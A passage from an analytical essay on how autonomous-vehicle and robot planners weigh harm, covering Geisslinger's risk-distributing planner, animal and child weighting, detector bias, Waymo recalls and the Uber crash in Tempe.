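|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 for one person, none for the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each | A | B | B |
| Certain harm of 1.0 for both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one, none for the other | B | A | B |
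| Certain harm of 0.6 for one and 0.5 for the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each | B | B | A |

The second row is the most troubling, because the equality principle rates certain, maximal harm to both people as better than a slight risk to one of them.

The planner gives less weight to a road user's risk if that person helped create the danger. Each road user gets a responsibility value $r_i$ of at least 0 and less than 1. It rises if a possible collision lies outside the area the person could legally have reached, as when a cyclist fails to yield. Motorized road users also get a small value for the danger their mass brings into traffic, however well they drive. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the reduced weight will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop.

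Together, the terms give

$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i r_iR_i$$

where $R_i$ is the risk to road user $i$ and each $w$ is the weight of a principle. The division by $n$ in the last term comes from the dissertation and is important. The original paper subtracts the sum without dividing it, although $J_B$ is an average. With five road users and a responsibility of 0.5, one person's risk would then enter as $R/5-R/2$, which is negative, so these two terms would reward the planner for endangering that person. With the division, the person's risk counts half as much as it otherwise would in the average, but never less than zero.

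Misclassifying an object affects all of these terms. If the planner mistakes the pedestrian in the example for a car, the calculated average risk and greatest harm both fall. The equality term can fall to zero because the planner calculates the same speed change for two cars of equal mass, although the pedestrian's real speed change would be twenty times the car's. The responsibility term may then reduce the pedestrian's calculated risk a little further, because the planner assigns the pedestrian the mass of a motor vehicle.

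### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimizes only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which doesn't calculate risk at all. They report that the ethical planner kept the risk to its own car close to the selfish planner's level and lowered the risk to others, especially vulnerable road users.

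For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey in which 247 people made nine choices like those in the table, judging as outsiders. On average, their answers implied weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the greatest harm. For 81% of participants, some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. Geisslinger does not consider the participants representative.

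With these weights, the 2,000 scenarios produced the following total harm. Each collision's harm is a probability of serious injury, so the totals can be read roughly as expected numbers of serious injuries.

| Planner | Own car | All other road users | Of these, vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
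| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner did less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish one. The table shows that harm to other road users who were not vulnerable rose from 3.16 to 4.23, while harm to the planner's own car rose by 0.51. More harm therefore shifted to other motorists than to the planner's own car, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift to the own car. Most of the benefit seems to come from counting everyone's risk, since minimizing average risk alone gave nearly the same results as the ethical planner's combination of principles. The planner based only on the greatest possible harm did more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish one.

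Limiting the acceptable risk to 1 in 100,000 also reduced the ethical planner's total harm, from 15.21 to 12.00. Tightening the limit to 1 in 1,000,000 raised the harm to 12.73, probably because the other road users in the simulation follow scripts and never react to the car. If the car slows down to be careful, it may be hit from behind.

The scripts also made it impossible to test responsibility, because avoiding a collision in such a simulation is always up to the automated car. The scenarios are harder than real traffic, and the totals are small enough that a few collisions could change the comparison.

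For systems that can misidentify road users, the most important limitation is that the planner always received the right class. The only uncertainty was in the forecast of where others would move, so the results show how well the planner distributes risk when it knows who is at risk. The harm totals also depend on the planner's own injury model, so the test would not reveal an error in that model. The code is public as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, so other researchers could run the same scenarios with some of the classes wrong.

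Critics have also objected to the planner on ethical grounds, beginning with Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) in their published reply, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to a later summary by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the reply objects that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The three invented choices confirm that they can conflict. Geisslinger treats this as a reason to combine the principles, but it also means that the outcome in hard cases depends on the weights, which are averages of answers that varied widely from person to person.

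### When every action causes a collision

An earlier planner, described in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020), compares harms only when every available action leads to a collision. In normal driving, it follows a route, obeys traffic rules and keeps its distance.

Each road user's harm is their speed change multiplied by a vulnerability constant, which serves as the harm weight for their class. In a collision between two vehicles, the speed change depends on their masses, much as in Geisslinger's formula. If the car hits a pedestrian, the planner assumes the pedestrian takes on the car's full speed and the car's occupants suffer no harm. The formula therefore depends on the class. For the pedestrian in the earlier example, the planner would calculate a speed change of 10 m/s for the pedestrian and none for the car. If it mistook the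 pedestrian for a car of equal mass, it would calculate 5 m/s for each.

The planner can then follow one of three policies:

- The utilitarian policy minimizes the sum of expected harms.
- The contractarian policy, also based on Rawls, starts from the action that spreads harm most evenly. It then reduces the largest harm as far as it can without increasing anyone else's.
- The egalitarian policy minimizes a sum in which each harm is weighted by its variance, to avoid large differences between people.

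In the simulated test, two pedestrians step into the road, and the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it meets an oncoming vehicle. The car hits a pedestrian under all three policies, at 3.1 m/s under the utilitarian policy, 4 m/s under the contractarian and 4.5 m/s under the egalitarian. Under the egalitarian policy, the car accelerates, even though this is predicted to hit both pedestrians, because hitting both spreads the harm more evenly than hitting one. De Moura's team concedes that this policy had worse consequences than the other two in this example and suggests that a different formula might work better.

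The vulnerability constants may have mattered more than the choice of policy. De Moura and colleagues set every constant to one because the speeds were too low for the available fatality statistics to distinguish pedestrians from car occupants. The utilitarian policy chose an action with a total harm of 4.96, of which 3.90 was to a pedestrian. Among the listed actions that spared both pedestrians, the lowest total was 10.36, all of it to people in the two vehicles. If a pedestrian's constant had been more than about 2.4 times a car occupant's, this second action would have had the lower total, and the car would have steered into the oncoming vehicle instead.

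### The risk as others would estimate it

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that planners such as Geisslinger's estimate every risk from the automated car's point of view. If the car cuts in from another driver's blind spot, it may have detected a large enough gap, but the other driver has no warning. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the automated car will do.

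They compared three versions in 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging and highway driving. The egoistic version minimizes risk as the car estimates it, the altruistic version minimizes risk as the others would estimate it, and the collective version minimizes the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk because it put the car in much more danger.

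Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that Geisslinger's planner does not account for differences in how severely a collision affects each side. This is doubtful, because the planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian a much larger speed change than a car and a separate injury curve. Their objection is stronger about what other people can see and predict, which the planner leaves out.

It is less clear how a real car would obtain that information. Models that predict a car's movements from another road user's point of view are still at an early stage, so the researchers set the uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, using the same level for everyone in a scenario. A practical version would probably also have to rely on class, since a truck driver and a cyclist have different blind spots. The reported reductions are in the planner's own risk estimates, not in injuries.

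### When the planner receives the risks ready-made

A robot arm that reaches into a crowded shelf often has to touch something. In *CaSCo* (Kumar, Liu and Sung, 2026), a planner that treated every movable object as untouchable failed in all 40 simulated scenes. The paper's own planner gives each object a number for how bad disturbing it would be, then looks for the motion with the lowest total. Each disturbed object counts once, however often it moves. A physics simulator predicts knock-on collisions, so pushing a cardboard box into a glass adds both objects' numbers to the total.

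This planner takes the harm weights as input and keeps them fixed while it plans. In the experiments, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, graded each object on a five-step scale from negligible to critical, and each grade corresponded to a fixed weight. The model had to consider what would happen if the robot disturbed the object, so an empty plastic cup and a cup of hot liquid could get different grades.

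Good weights are not enough if the planner assumes that objects stay where they are. It may choose to touch an object because its weight is low, then knock that object into a fragile one. On cluttered tabletops, a planner that used the same weights as CaSCo but made this assumption had a median total risk of 42, against 25 for CaSCo. A planner that made the same assumption and weighted all objects equally also had a median of 25. However, these medians include only successful runs, and the two simpler planners succeeded in 70% and 55% of the scenes, while CaSCo succeeded in all of them. In matched scenes, CaSCo had a lower average risk than either.

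Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the simulator's accuracy, and their robot replans if objects move differently than expected. The method has no similar check on the weights. If the model mistakes a full cup for an empty one, the planner will push it aside for as long as that ranks as the best option. The experiments couldn't measure the effect of such mistakes, because the researchers scored every planner with the same weights CaSCo used for planning.

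### A low damage score for a utility pole

Waymo's driverless cars have used a score that resembles a harm weight. On May 21, 2024, one of them hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. The collision caused some damage to the car, which had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. On June 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 672 vehicles.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur only if four conditions coincided. The pole, or a similar permanent object, had to be within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had to have given it "a low damage score". The object had to be in the car's intended path, and there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

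The name suggests an estimate of how much damage a collision would do, but Waymo doesn't explain how the system computes the score or whether it refers to damage to the car, the object or people. The filing also doesn't give a cause for the defect. The system may have mistaken the pole for something flimsy, or recognized it and assigned too low a score. The score may even have been a fair estimate of the danger to people, since the car was empty and moving slowly. In that case, the mistake was allowing the car to drive into the pole because its score was low.

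The other three conditions show how much the score's effect depended on the surroundings. A mapped road edge or another obstacle beside the pole could have prevented the collision without changing the score. To fix the defect, Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and similar objects, and added hard road edges to the map between these objects and the drivable surface.

A second recall, filed in May 2025 and covering 1,212 vehicles, concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions seven such collisions cited by the US road safety regulator and nine more that the company reported, none of which caused injuries. It attributes them to how the system detected the object or how it responded, and says that software released in November 2024 made such collisions much less likely. This recall is not good evidence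 of the same fault as the first. A thin chain might well get a low damage score, but the report doesn't mention damage scores, and the cars could have hit the chains because they detected them too late or not at all.

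## Where object classes and moral weight come apart

A harm weight can differ from moral weight even when the label is correct and the weight is the one the designer intended. This can happen because the scale adds together different kinds of harm or cannot represent harm to an animal. It can also happen because the class is too broad and gives the same weight to people who would suffer very differently in the same collision.

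### One number for several kinds of harm

A collision can endanger the people in the car, cost the object's owner money and hurt the object if it is alive. Suppose a designer scores each harm from 0 to 10 for a collision at 50 km/h and adds up the scores. The scores are invented.

| Object | Danger to the car's occupants | Loss to the owner | Harm to the object itself | Harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
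| Concrete block | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Expensive parked bicycle | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

A planner that receives only the last column treats all three objects alike. That may be what the designer wanted at 50 km/h, but the parts of each sum change differently with speed. At walking pace the block hardly endangers anyone, so its weight should fall almost to 0, while the dog can still die under a wheel and should keep a weight of about 8. A planner given a single number also can't put people before property, because the bicycle's total doesn't show how much of it is danger to people. Waymo's "damage score" for the utility pole has the same ambiguity.

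A scale of this kind gives large animals more weight than small ones. Hitting a moose can kill the people in a car, so a moose gets a high weight even from a designer who cares nothing for moose, while a cat gets a low weight because hitting one barely damages the car.

### Animals on a scale of human injury

Geisslinger's harm scale counts only injuries to people. Even if the classifier is certain that an object is a cat, running it over counts as no harm unless doing so endangers someone in traffic.

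Giving the cat even a very small moral weight can change whether the car should brake. Suppose that braking gently would certainly save the cat but would add a 1 in 10 million chance of seriously injuring a person. The car shouldn't brake if the cat's death counts for nothing, but if it counts for one hundred-thousandth of a serious human injury, braking prevents a hundred times as much expected harm as it adds.

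The German ethics commission's seventh rule gives people priority over animals and property in dangerous situations that no precaution could avoid. It doesn't require a planner to compare the risks to people first in every situation and consider animals only to break a tie. Under such a strict ranking, animals would almost never affect the choice, because two trajectories almost never have exactly the same risk to people. A planner could instead limit the risk to people, as Geisslinger's does, and let harm to animals influence the choice among trajectories within that limit.

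Many detectors also lack a class for animals. The nuScenes driving dataset includes one, but its standard detection benchmark uses only ten classes, none of them for animals.

When a driverless car kills an animal, the public evidence rarely shows whether the car failed to detect the animal, mislabeled it or gave it too little weight. Shortly before midnight on October 27, 2025, a Waymo ran over KitKat, a well-known shop cat, on 16th Street in San Francisco. Waymo said the car had stopped to pick up passengers and that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". In December, the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2025) obtained video from the shop that shows KitKat under the car for about 25 seconds before it drove off. A woman crouched by the front right tire and tried to get him out, and the car left within seconds of her stepping back.

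Two witnesses said KitKat first sat in front of the car for several seconds. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics center at George Mason University, told Mission Local (2025) in November that the car had almost certainly detected him there, but could not detect him once he was underneath and had no memory that he was there. Other experts said driverless cars carry no sensors underneath because dirt would soon disable them. This account fits the video, but Cummings was reasoning from outside Waymo. The company did not answer Mission Local's requests for the car's footage, and the reports do not establish whether the software labeled KitKat as an animal or how much weight it gives animals.

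A low weight was probably not the main problem. Waiting another minute would have had almost no downside, so even a tiny weight could have kept the car still if the planner's data had shown that a cat was there. The planner's calculation could omit a person under the car in the same way. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi failed to detect a woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet.

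Waymo did comment on detection in an earlier case, a dog's death in San Francisco in May 2023, which Guzman (2023) reported in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*. Waymo said that its system correctly identified the dog, which ran out from behind a parked vehicle, but could not avoid it. If that is right, giving the dog more moral weight would have saved it only if the car could have braked or swerved harder than it did.

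On March 31, 2026, an Avride car killed a duck near a park lake in Austin, Texas, where she had a nest. The car was driving itself, with a human safety operator behind the wheel. Landymore (2026), in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*, quotes a resident who wrote that it "didn't slow down or hesitate at all". Avride replayed the scene several times in simulation and was considering improvements, according to *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Less is known about this case than about the others in this section, and these accounts don't show whether the car detected the duck. It may have missed her, detected a bird and predicted that she would fly away, or recognized her but given her too little weight to justify braking. Avride could use the car's logs to tell these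 explanations apart, and each would require a different fix. Avride was able to take immediate measures without knowing which was correct. It kept its cars off the roads around the lake and, as Audacy reported, gave its safety staff additional guidance.

The register lists the duck's death under "property damage" and links it to a federal report of a crash with a passenger car, which is probably a different event.

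### How much an animal should count

Philosophers disagree about how much an animal's death matters, but few of their views support a weight of zero. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whatever the species. This doesn't make a duck's death as bad as a person's, because a person usually has more to lose. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), argued that the same loss also matters less when it happens to a being with lower moral status, which depends on its mental capacities. The difference between them is easy to write down. If $h$ is the size of the loss and $s$ is the status of the being that suffers it, then

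$$\text{moral weight}=s\times h$$

Singer gives every being that can suffer the same status $s$, while Kagan lets it vary. Suppose a duck loses a hundredth as much by dying as a person does. On Singer's view, the duck's death counts for 1/100 of a person's. On Kagan's, it counts for 1/1,000 if the duck's status is a tenth of a person's. These numbers are made up, but the car in the earlier example braked for a cat with a far lower moral weight.

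By contrast, Peter Carruthers argued in *The Animals Issue* (1992) that animals have no direct moral claims, and that we should spare them because of what cruelty shows about our character and because other people care about them. On his view, KitKat's death could still count because people mourned it, so a weight of zero would again be too low.

These theories apply only to beings that can feel. There is little doubt that cats and ducks can. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in 2024, describes strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. It also describes a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including crabs and insects. A planner on a coastal road may therefore encounter crabs, whose capacity to suffer is uncertain.

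Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018) compares three ways to treat a being that may or may not be sentient: ignore it unless it is certainly sentient, treat it as sentient whenever there is doubt, or multiply the moral weight it would have if sentient by the probability that it is. The third fits easily into a harm-minimizing objective. For example, if a crab has a 30% probability of being sentient and would have a weight of 2 if it were, its expected weight is 0.6.

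However, nobody can check whether the 30% is well calibrated. A developer can compare a classifier's probabilities with labeled images, but there is no set of crabs whose sentience is already known. Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) relies less on such numbers. Birch asks whether the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility and, if it does, would have panels of citizens decide which precautions are proportionate. This approach also helps with insects. A car can kill a great many on a summer drive, and if each had a small expected weight, the total might justify driving slowly all summer. A panel could decide that this precaution is disproportionate and still want cars to stop for crabs.

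### Different people in one class

A system may label a healthy adult, a child and a wheelchair user all as "pedestrian". Even if their lives count equally, the same collision may harm them differently. Suppose it would seriously injure 20% of healthy adults and 60% of frail people, and one pedestrian in ten is frail. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 24%. A planner that uses this average for everyone is nearly right for most people but underestimates the risk to a frail person by more than half. It will therefore accept trajectories that it would reject if it identified the person as frail.

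Pedestrians also differ in how they move, and there is little data to learn this from. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) says the main driving datasets don't distinguish between people with and without mobility aids. nuScenes is a partial exception because it labels wheelchairs. But its detection benchmark ignores that label, as it ignores animals, so a detector can miss every wheelchair user in the test without lowering its score.

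Liu and colleagues captured more than 28,000 images of pedestrians in nine categories, including cane users and people pushing someone in a wheelchair. The best of seven detectors scored 49.5% on a standard measure that combines misses, false alarms and how closely the detector's boxes fit the people. The people in the images were graduate students acting with borrowed aids, and the camera stood on a four-meter pole in a parking lot, so the score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a car.

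### The case for coarse classes

For unavoidable accidents, the German commission's ninth rule bans distinguishing people by personal features, which rules out dividing pedestrians into finer classes and giving each its own weight. The rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The reasoning is that people have equal worth and that a programmer has no standing to decide in advance whose life matters less.

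Finer weights can also penalize people for taking precautions. The philosopher Patrick Lin gave the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Minimizing injury would mean hitting the one with the helmet.

A camera may also be unable to distinguish a short adult from a twelve-year-old at a distance. Even the people who label training data sometimes guess. For *LTV-YOLO* (Jirjees, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), annotators separated children from adults by height, body proportions and clothing, with no record of anyone's age. If children had twice the weight of adults, each wrong guess would double or halve the weight given to someone's safety. Kagan himself thought morality might have to use a few broad levels of status, because people cannot assess every individual.

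Personal characteristics can also influence a system's decisions when nobody has chosen any weights for them. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a personal characteristic to each of 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then asked four language models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, the least consistent, had a median stopping rate of about 70% across groups, but stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralyzed. It stopped 92% of the time when the text gave no gender and 61% when the pedestrian was female. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralyzed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of those with any other disability label. GPT-4o showed few significant differences.

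Three of the four models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and none was driving a car. Qwen-3 may also have taken "paralyzed" to mean that the person wouldn't step into the road, but that can't explain the result for women. A planner that received only the label "pedestrian" could not have treated paralyzed people or women differently.

Coarse object classes hide real differences in danger. German road traffic regulations partly address this by requiring drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help. A car may therefore have to recognize a child to drive legally, then disregard the child's age if a crash becomes unavoidable. One reason to treat the two situations differently is that slowing down near a school usually protects the children without endangering anyone else, whereas giving a child more weight in a crash moves the danger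 onto another person. A designer can also protect frail people without identifying them, by assuming that every pedestrian is as easily injured as a frail person. The car would then brake more often and shift more risk to its own occupants.

### What the public would choose

Many people would weigh lives differently from the German commission. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website chose which of two groups a car should kill when it could not spare both. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

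The preference for sparing humans over animals agrees with the commission's rules, but the preference for sparing the young conflicts with them, as Awad and colleagues point out. Respondents also didn't always put humans first. When the researchers ranked individual characters, a baby in a stroller came first and a cat last, but a criminal ranked below a dog.

One objection to taking harm weights from these answers is that the participants were volunteers, many of them young, male and college-educated. Another is that the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia, so a carmaker would have to choose whose preferences to use. The game also forced people to choose a side. When Bigman and Gray offered the option of treating both sides equally, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), most people took it.

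A more basic objection is that a common preference can be unjust. Participants also tended to spare people of higher social status, and hardly anyone would defend building that into a car. Awad and colleagues argued that regulators should know what the public thinks, because people may reject cars whose rules offend them, but they didn't propose copying the answers into software. Because of that risk of rejection, regulators should explain a ban on age weights carefully rather than drop it.

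The Moral Machine game leaves out identification, the hardest part for a system that can misidentify people. Players knew for certain which characters were children, doctors or criminals, and which would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that this was technologically unrealistic. A real car would have to infer that someone was a child, and current detectors often fail to detect children at all.

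### Equal weights, unequal protection

If a detector misses someone, the planner's sum has no term for that person. Let $d_g$ be the share of people in group $g$ whom the detector finds, and let $w$ be the harm weight, which is the same for everyone. The average weight that members of the group actually receive is

$$d_g\times w+(1-d_g)\times 0=d_g\,w$$

Two groups with equal moral weights get unequal protection whenever the detector finds one more often than the other. Content filters can similarly treat people unequally because their errors vary by language and dialect.

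The clearest evidence concerns children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detection methods, which on average missed children 1.3 times as often as adults. The 24 most accurate methods all missed children more often than adults. But the test had only 589 labeled people, about 7% of them children. The photographs were not taken from cars, and Brandão assigned all the ages himself.

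Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, using eight neural-network detectors and 8,311 street images from four driving datasets. They included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. If a planner gave each detected person a harm weight of 100 and each missed person none, children would receive an average weight of 56 and adults 76. The German rule against distinctions by age would not prevent this, because the planner makes no such distinction. The result is also the opposite of the preference for sparing the young in the Moral Machine.

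More accurate detectors did not close the gap. Cascade R-CNN, the best at finding adults, missed 5.12% of them and 26.57% of the children, a difference of 21 percentage points, about the same as the average. Children's small size probably explains part of this, since detectors are less accurate on people who fill fewer pixels. At night the average miss rates rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults. The detectors also missed women more often than men at night, by 3.4 points, though not by day. The child figures come from only 591 children, of whom fewer than a hundred appeared at night.

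These miss rates are for single images, but a moving car captures many images of the same person. If misses were independent, a car would miss a child in five images in a row 1.6% of the time and an adult less than 0.1% of the time. But a child who is hard to see in one image is probably hard to see in the next, so repeated images help less than this. Brandão adds that most driverless cars also use lidar, which measures distance with laser light and may miss different people than cameras do.

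The evidence that detectors perform worse on darker-skinned pedestrians is weaker than often assumed. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight detectors on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. When a detection had to overlap the person's true outline box by at least 75%, the average scores were 67.1% for the lighter group and 55.9% for the darker one. When the required overlap was 50%, the scores were almost equal, at 92.0% and 91.4%. So the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people, which could still give a planner the wrong position for someone. Wilson and colleagues warned that their estimates for the darker group could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a gap of five points would take about 16,000 people.

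The first version of Li and colleagues' study also seemed to find a skin-tone gap in detection. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned people. The revised paper no longer supports this. Its average miss rates are 30.15% for light-skinned and 29.71% for dark-skinned pedestrians, and the three detectors with a significant difference missed light-skinned people more often.

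The largest recent test, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), examined posture instead. It ran eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at finding people seen from the side, which is how a driver sees someone crossing the road. They were also worse at finding people whose legs were together or whose arms were straight. The study doesn't compare ages or skin tones, so the gap for children has not yet been replicated on this scale.

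The detector has to be fixed, because the planner can apply a higher weight only to children whom the car has detected. To bring the children's average in Li and colleagues' test up to the adults' 76, the weight for a child would have to be about 136. Detected children would then get more protection than adults, while the other 44% would still get none.

Jirjees and colleagues designed a detector to find children and other small figures in images from thermal cameras, which register body heat. On their own set of images of young pedestrians, it scored 91%, compared with 81% to 85% for four other models trained on the same images. It had no such lead on two public thermal datasets. The result is promising for cars with thermal cameras, but it would narrow the gap between detection of children and adults only if detection of adults improved less.

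Developers can also change the training. Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight given to darker-skinned people in training, and the stricter score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for that group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for the lighter-skinned group, narrowing the gap by about a point. Katare, Noguero and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users*, combined extra examples of rare classes with higher penalties for getting them wrong. This raised one measure of detection quality from 71.3% to 75.6% in one type of network and from 74.9% to 79.2% in another. Their classes were pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Applying the method to children would require knowing which pedestrians in the training images are children.

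Developers therefore need finer categories for training and testing than a planner should use in a crash. Collecting images for these categories is hard because, as Brandão notes, privacy law may restrict street images with recognizable personal features, and some countries specifically protect children from being photographed. But without such labels, a company can report that its detector finds 95% of pedestrians and not know that it misses a quarter of the children.

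## How a wrong or changing label reaches the brakes

A perception error can be large and still leave the car's action unchanged, as with the dark shape in the lane. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) bases its model of collision rates on this point. It separates errors that understate danger, such as missing a stopped car or placing it too far away, from errors that overstate it, such as reporting an object that isn't there. Either kind counts as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision, so that the car omits an emergency maneuver it needed or makes one it didn't need. For example, a phantom object in the next lane usually isn't safety-relevant, because the car usually doesn't make an emergency maneuver in response to it.

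A car following another brakes when the measured gap is shorter than the gap it needs. Suppose it needs 60 meters and the real gap is 50. If the software wrongly measures 58 meters, the car still brakes, but at 62 it doesn't. Oboril and colleagues estimated from drone recordings of German highways that cars spend about 20% of their time in situations where missing the vehicle ahead could cause a collision.

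Overstating danger was less of a threat in their highway scenario. Needless hard braking at 130 km/h would cause a severe crash only if it lasted about a second and another car was less than 20 meters behind. Manufacturers still recall cars for needless braking. Justia's *Ford Escape 2023* reprints a recall notice for cars whose misaligned radar could misclassify an overhead object as one in the car's path and make the car slow or stop unexpectedly.

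Misclassifying a pedestrian as a vehicle can change the path a self-driving car's software predicts for her, as it did in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

### Tempe: the label set the predicted path

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

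Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 meters ahead. The software reported no sensor failures and kept tracking an object at her position until the crash. It failed to predict her path, largely because of how it used labels.

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a more technical account of the crash, explains how the label shaped the forecast. The software normally assumed a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. To predict the object's path, it combined this assumed goal with the object's tracking history, the places where it had already detected the object. If the label changed, the software discarded the history and started again. The software assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", so it treated the object as standing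 still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

Losing the history matters because a person crosses a road slowly. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves only 15 centimeters in a tenth of a second, which could be mistaken for measurement noise. In three seconds, she moves 4.5 meters, more than the width of a lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed of the SUV | Label | Predicted path | Response |
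|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | other | standing still | none |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | vehicle | standing still | none |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | vehicle | along the lane to the left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the left lane and standing still | none |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | bicycle | standing still | none |
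| 2.5 | 72 km/h | bicycle | along the lane to the left | none |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | other | standing still, partly in the SUV's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | bicycle | in the SUV's lane | holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | bicycle | in the SUV's lane | sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | | | operator starts to steer |

The SUV had begun to slow down before the emergency only because its route included a right turn just ahead.

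The NTSB's description of the software mentions no harm weights, but adding or raising them probably would not have helped. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the SUV's way, whichever label it gave her, so a weight would have had no predicted collision to multiply. Software that carried forward a probability for each class, instead of one changing label, could at least have kept a crossing path among its forecasts.

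The correct label might not have been enough either. The software assigned pedestrians no goal when they were away from crosswalks. It could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only while the label stayed the same. The NTSB attributes the failure to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking. The omission is strange because Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests, and Uber trained them to watch for jaywalkers.

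### Why the SUV didn't brake

At 2.5 seconds before impact, the SUV still had just enough room to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted strength. Within these limits, a car going 72 km/h needs about 42 meters to stop, and the SUV was about 48 meters from the point of impact, based on its logged speeds. But the software had relabeled Herzberg as a bicycle a tenth of a second earlier, and it predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

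When the software predicted a collision, the car was about 22 meters from the pedestrian. Avoiding her required harder braking than the limits allowed, which triggered a procedure Uber called action suppression. The software held back its braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

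When the second ended, the software followed another rule. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not use it to reduce the speed of impact, but would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. It did this 0.2 seconds before impact.

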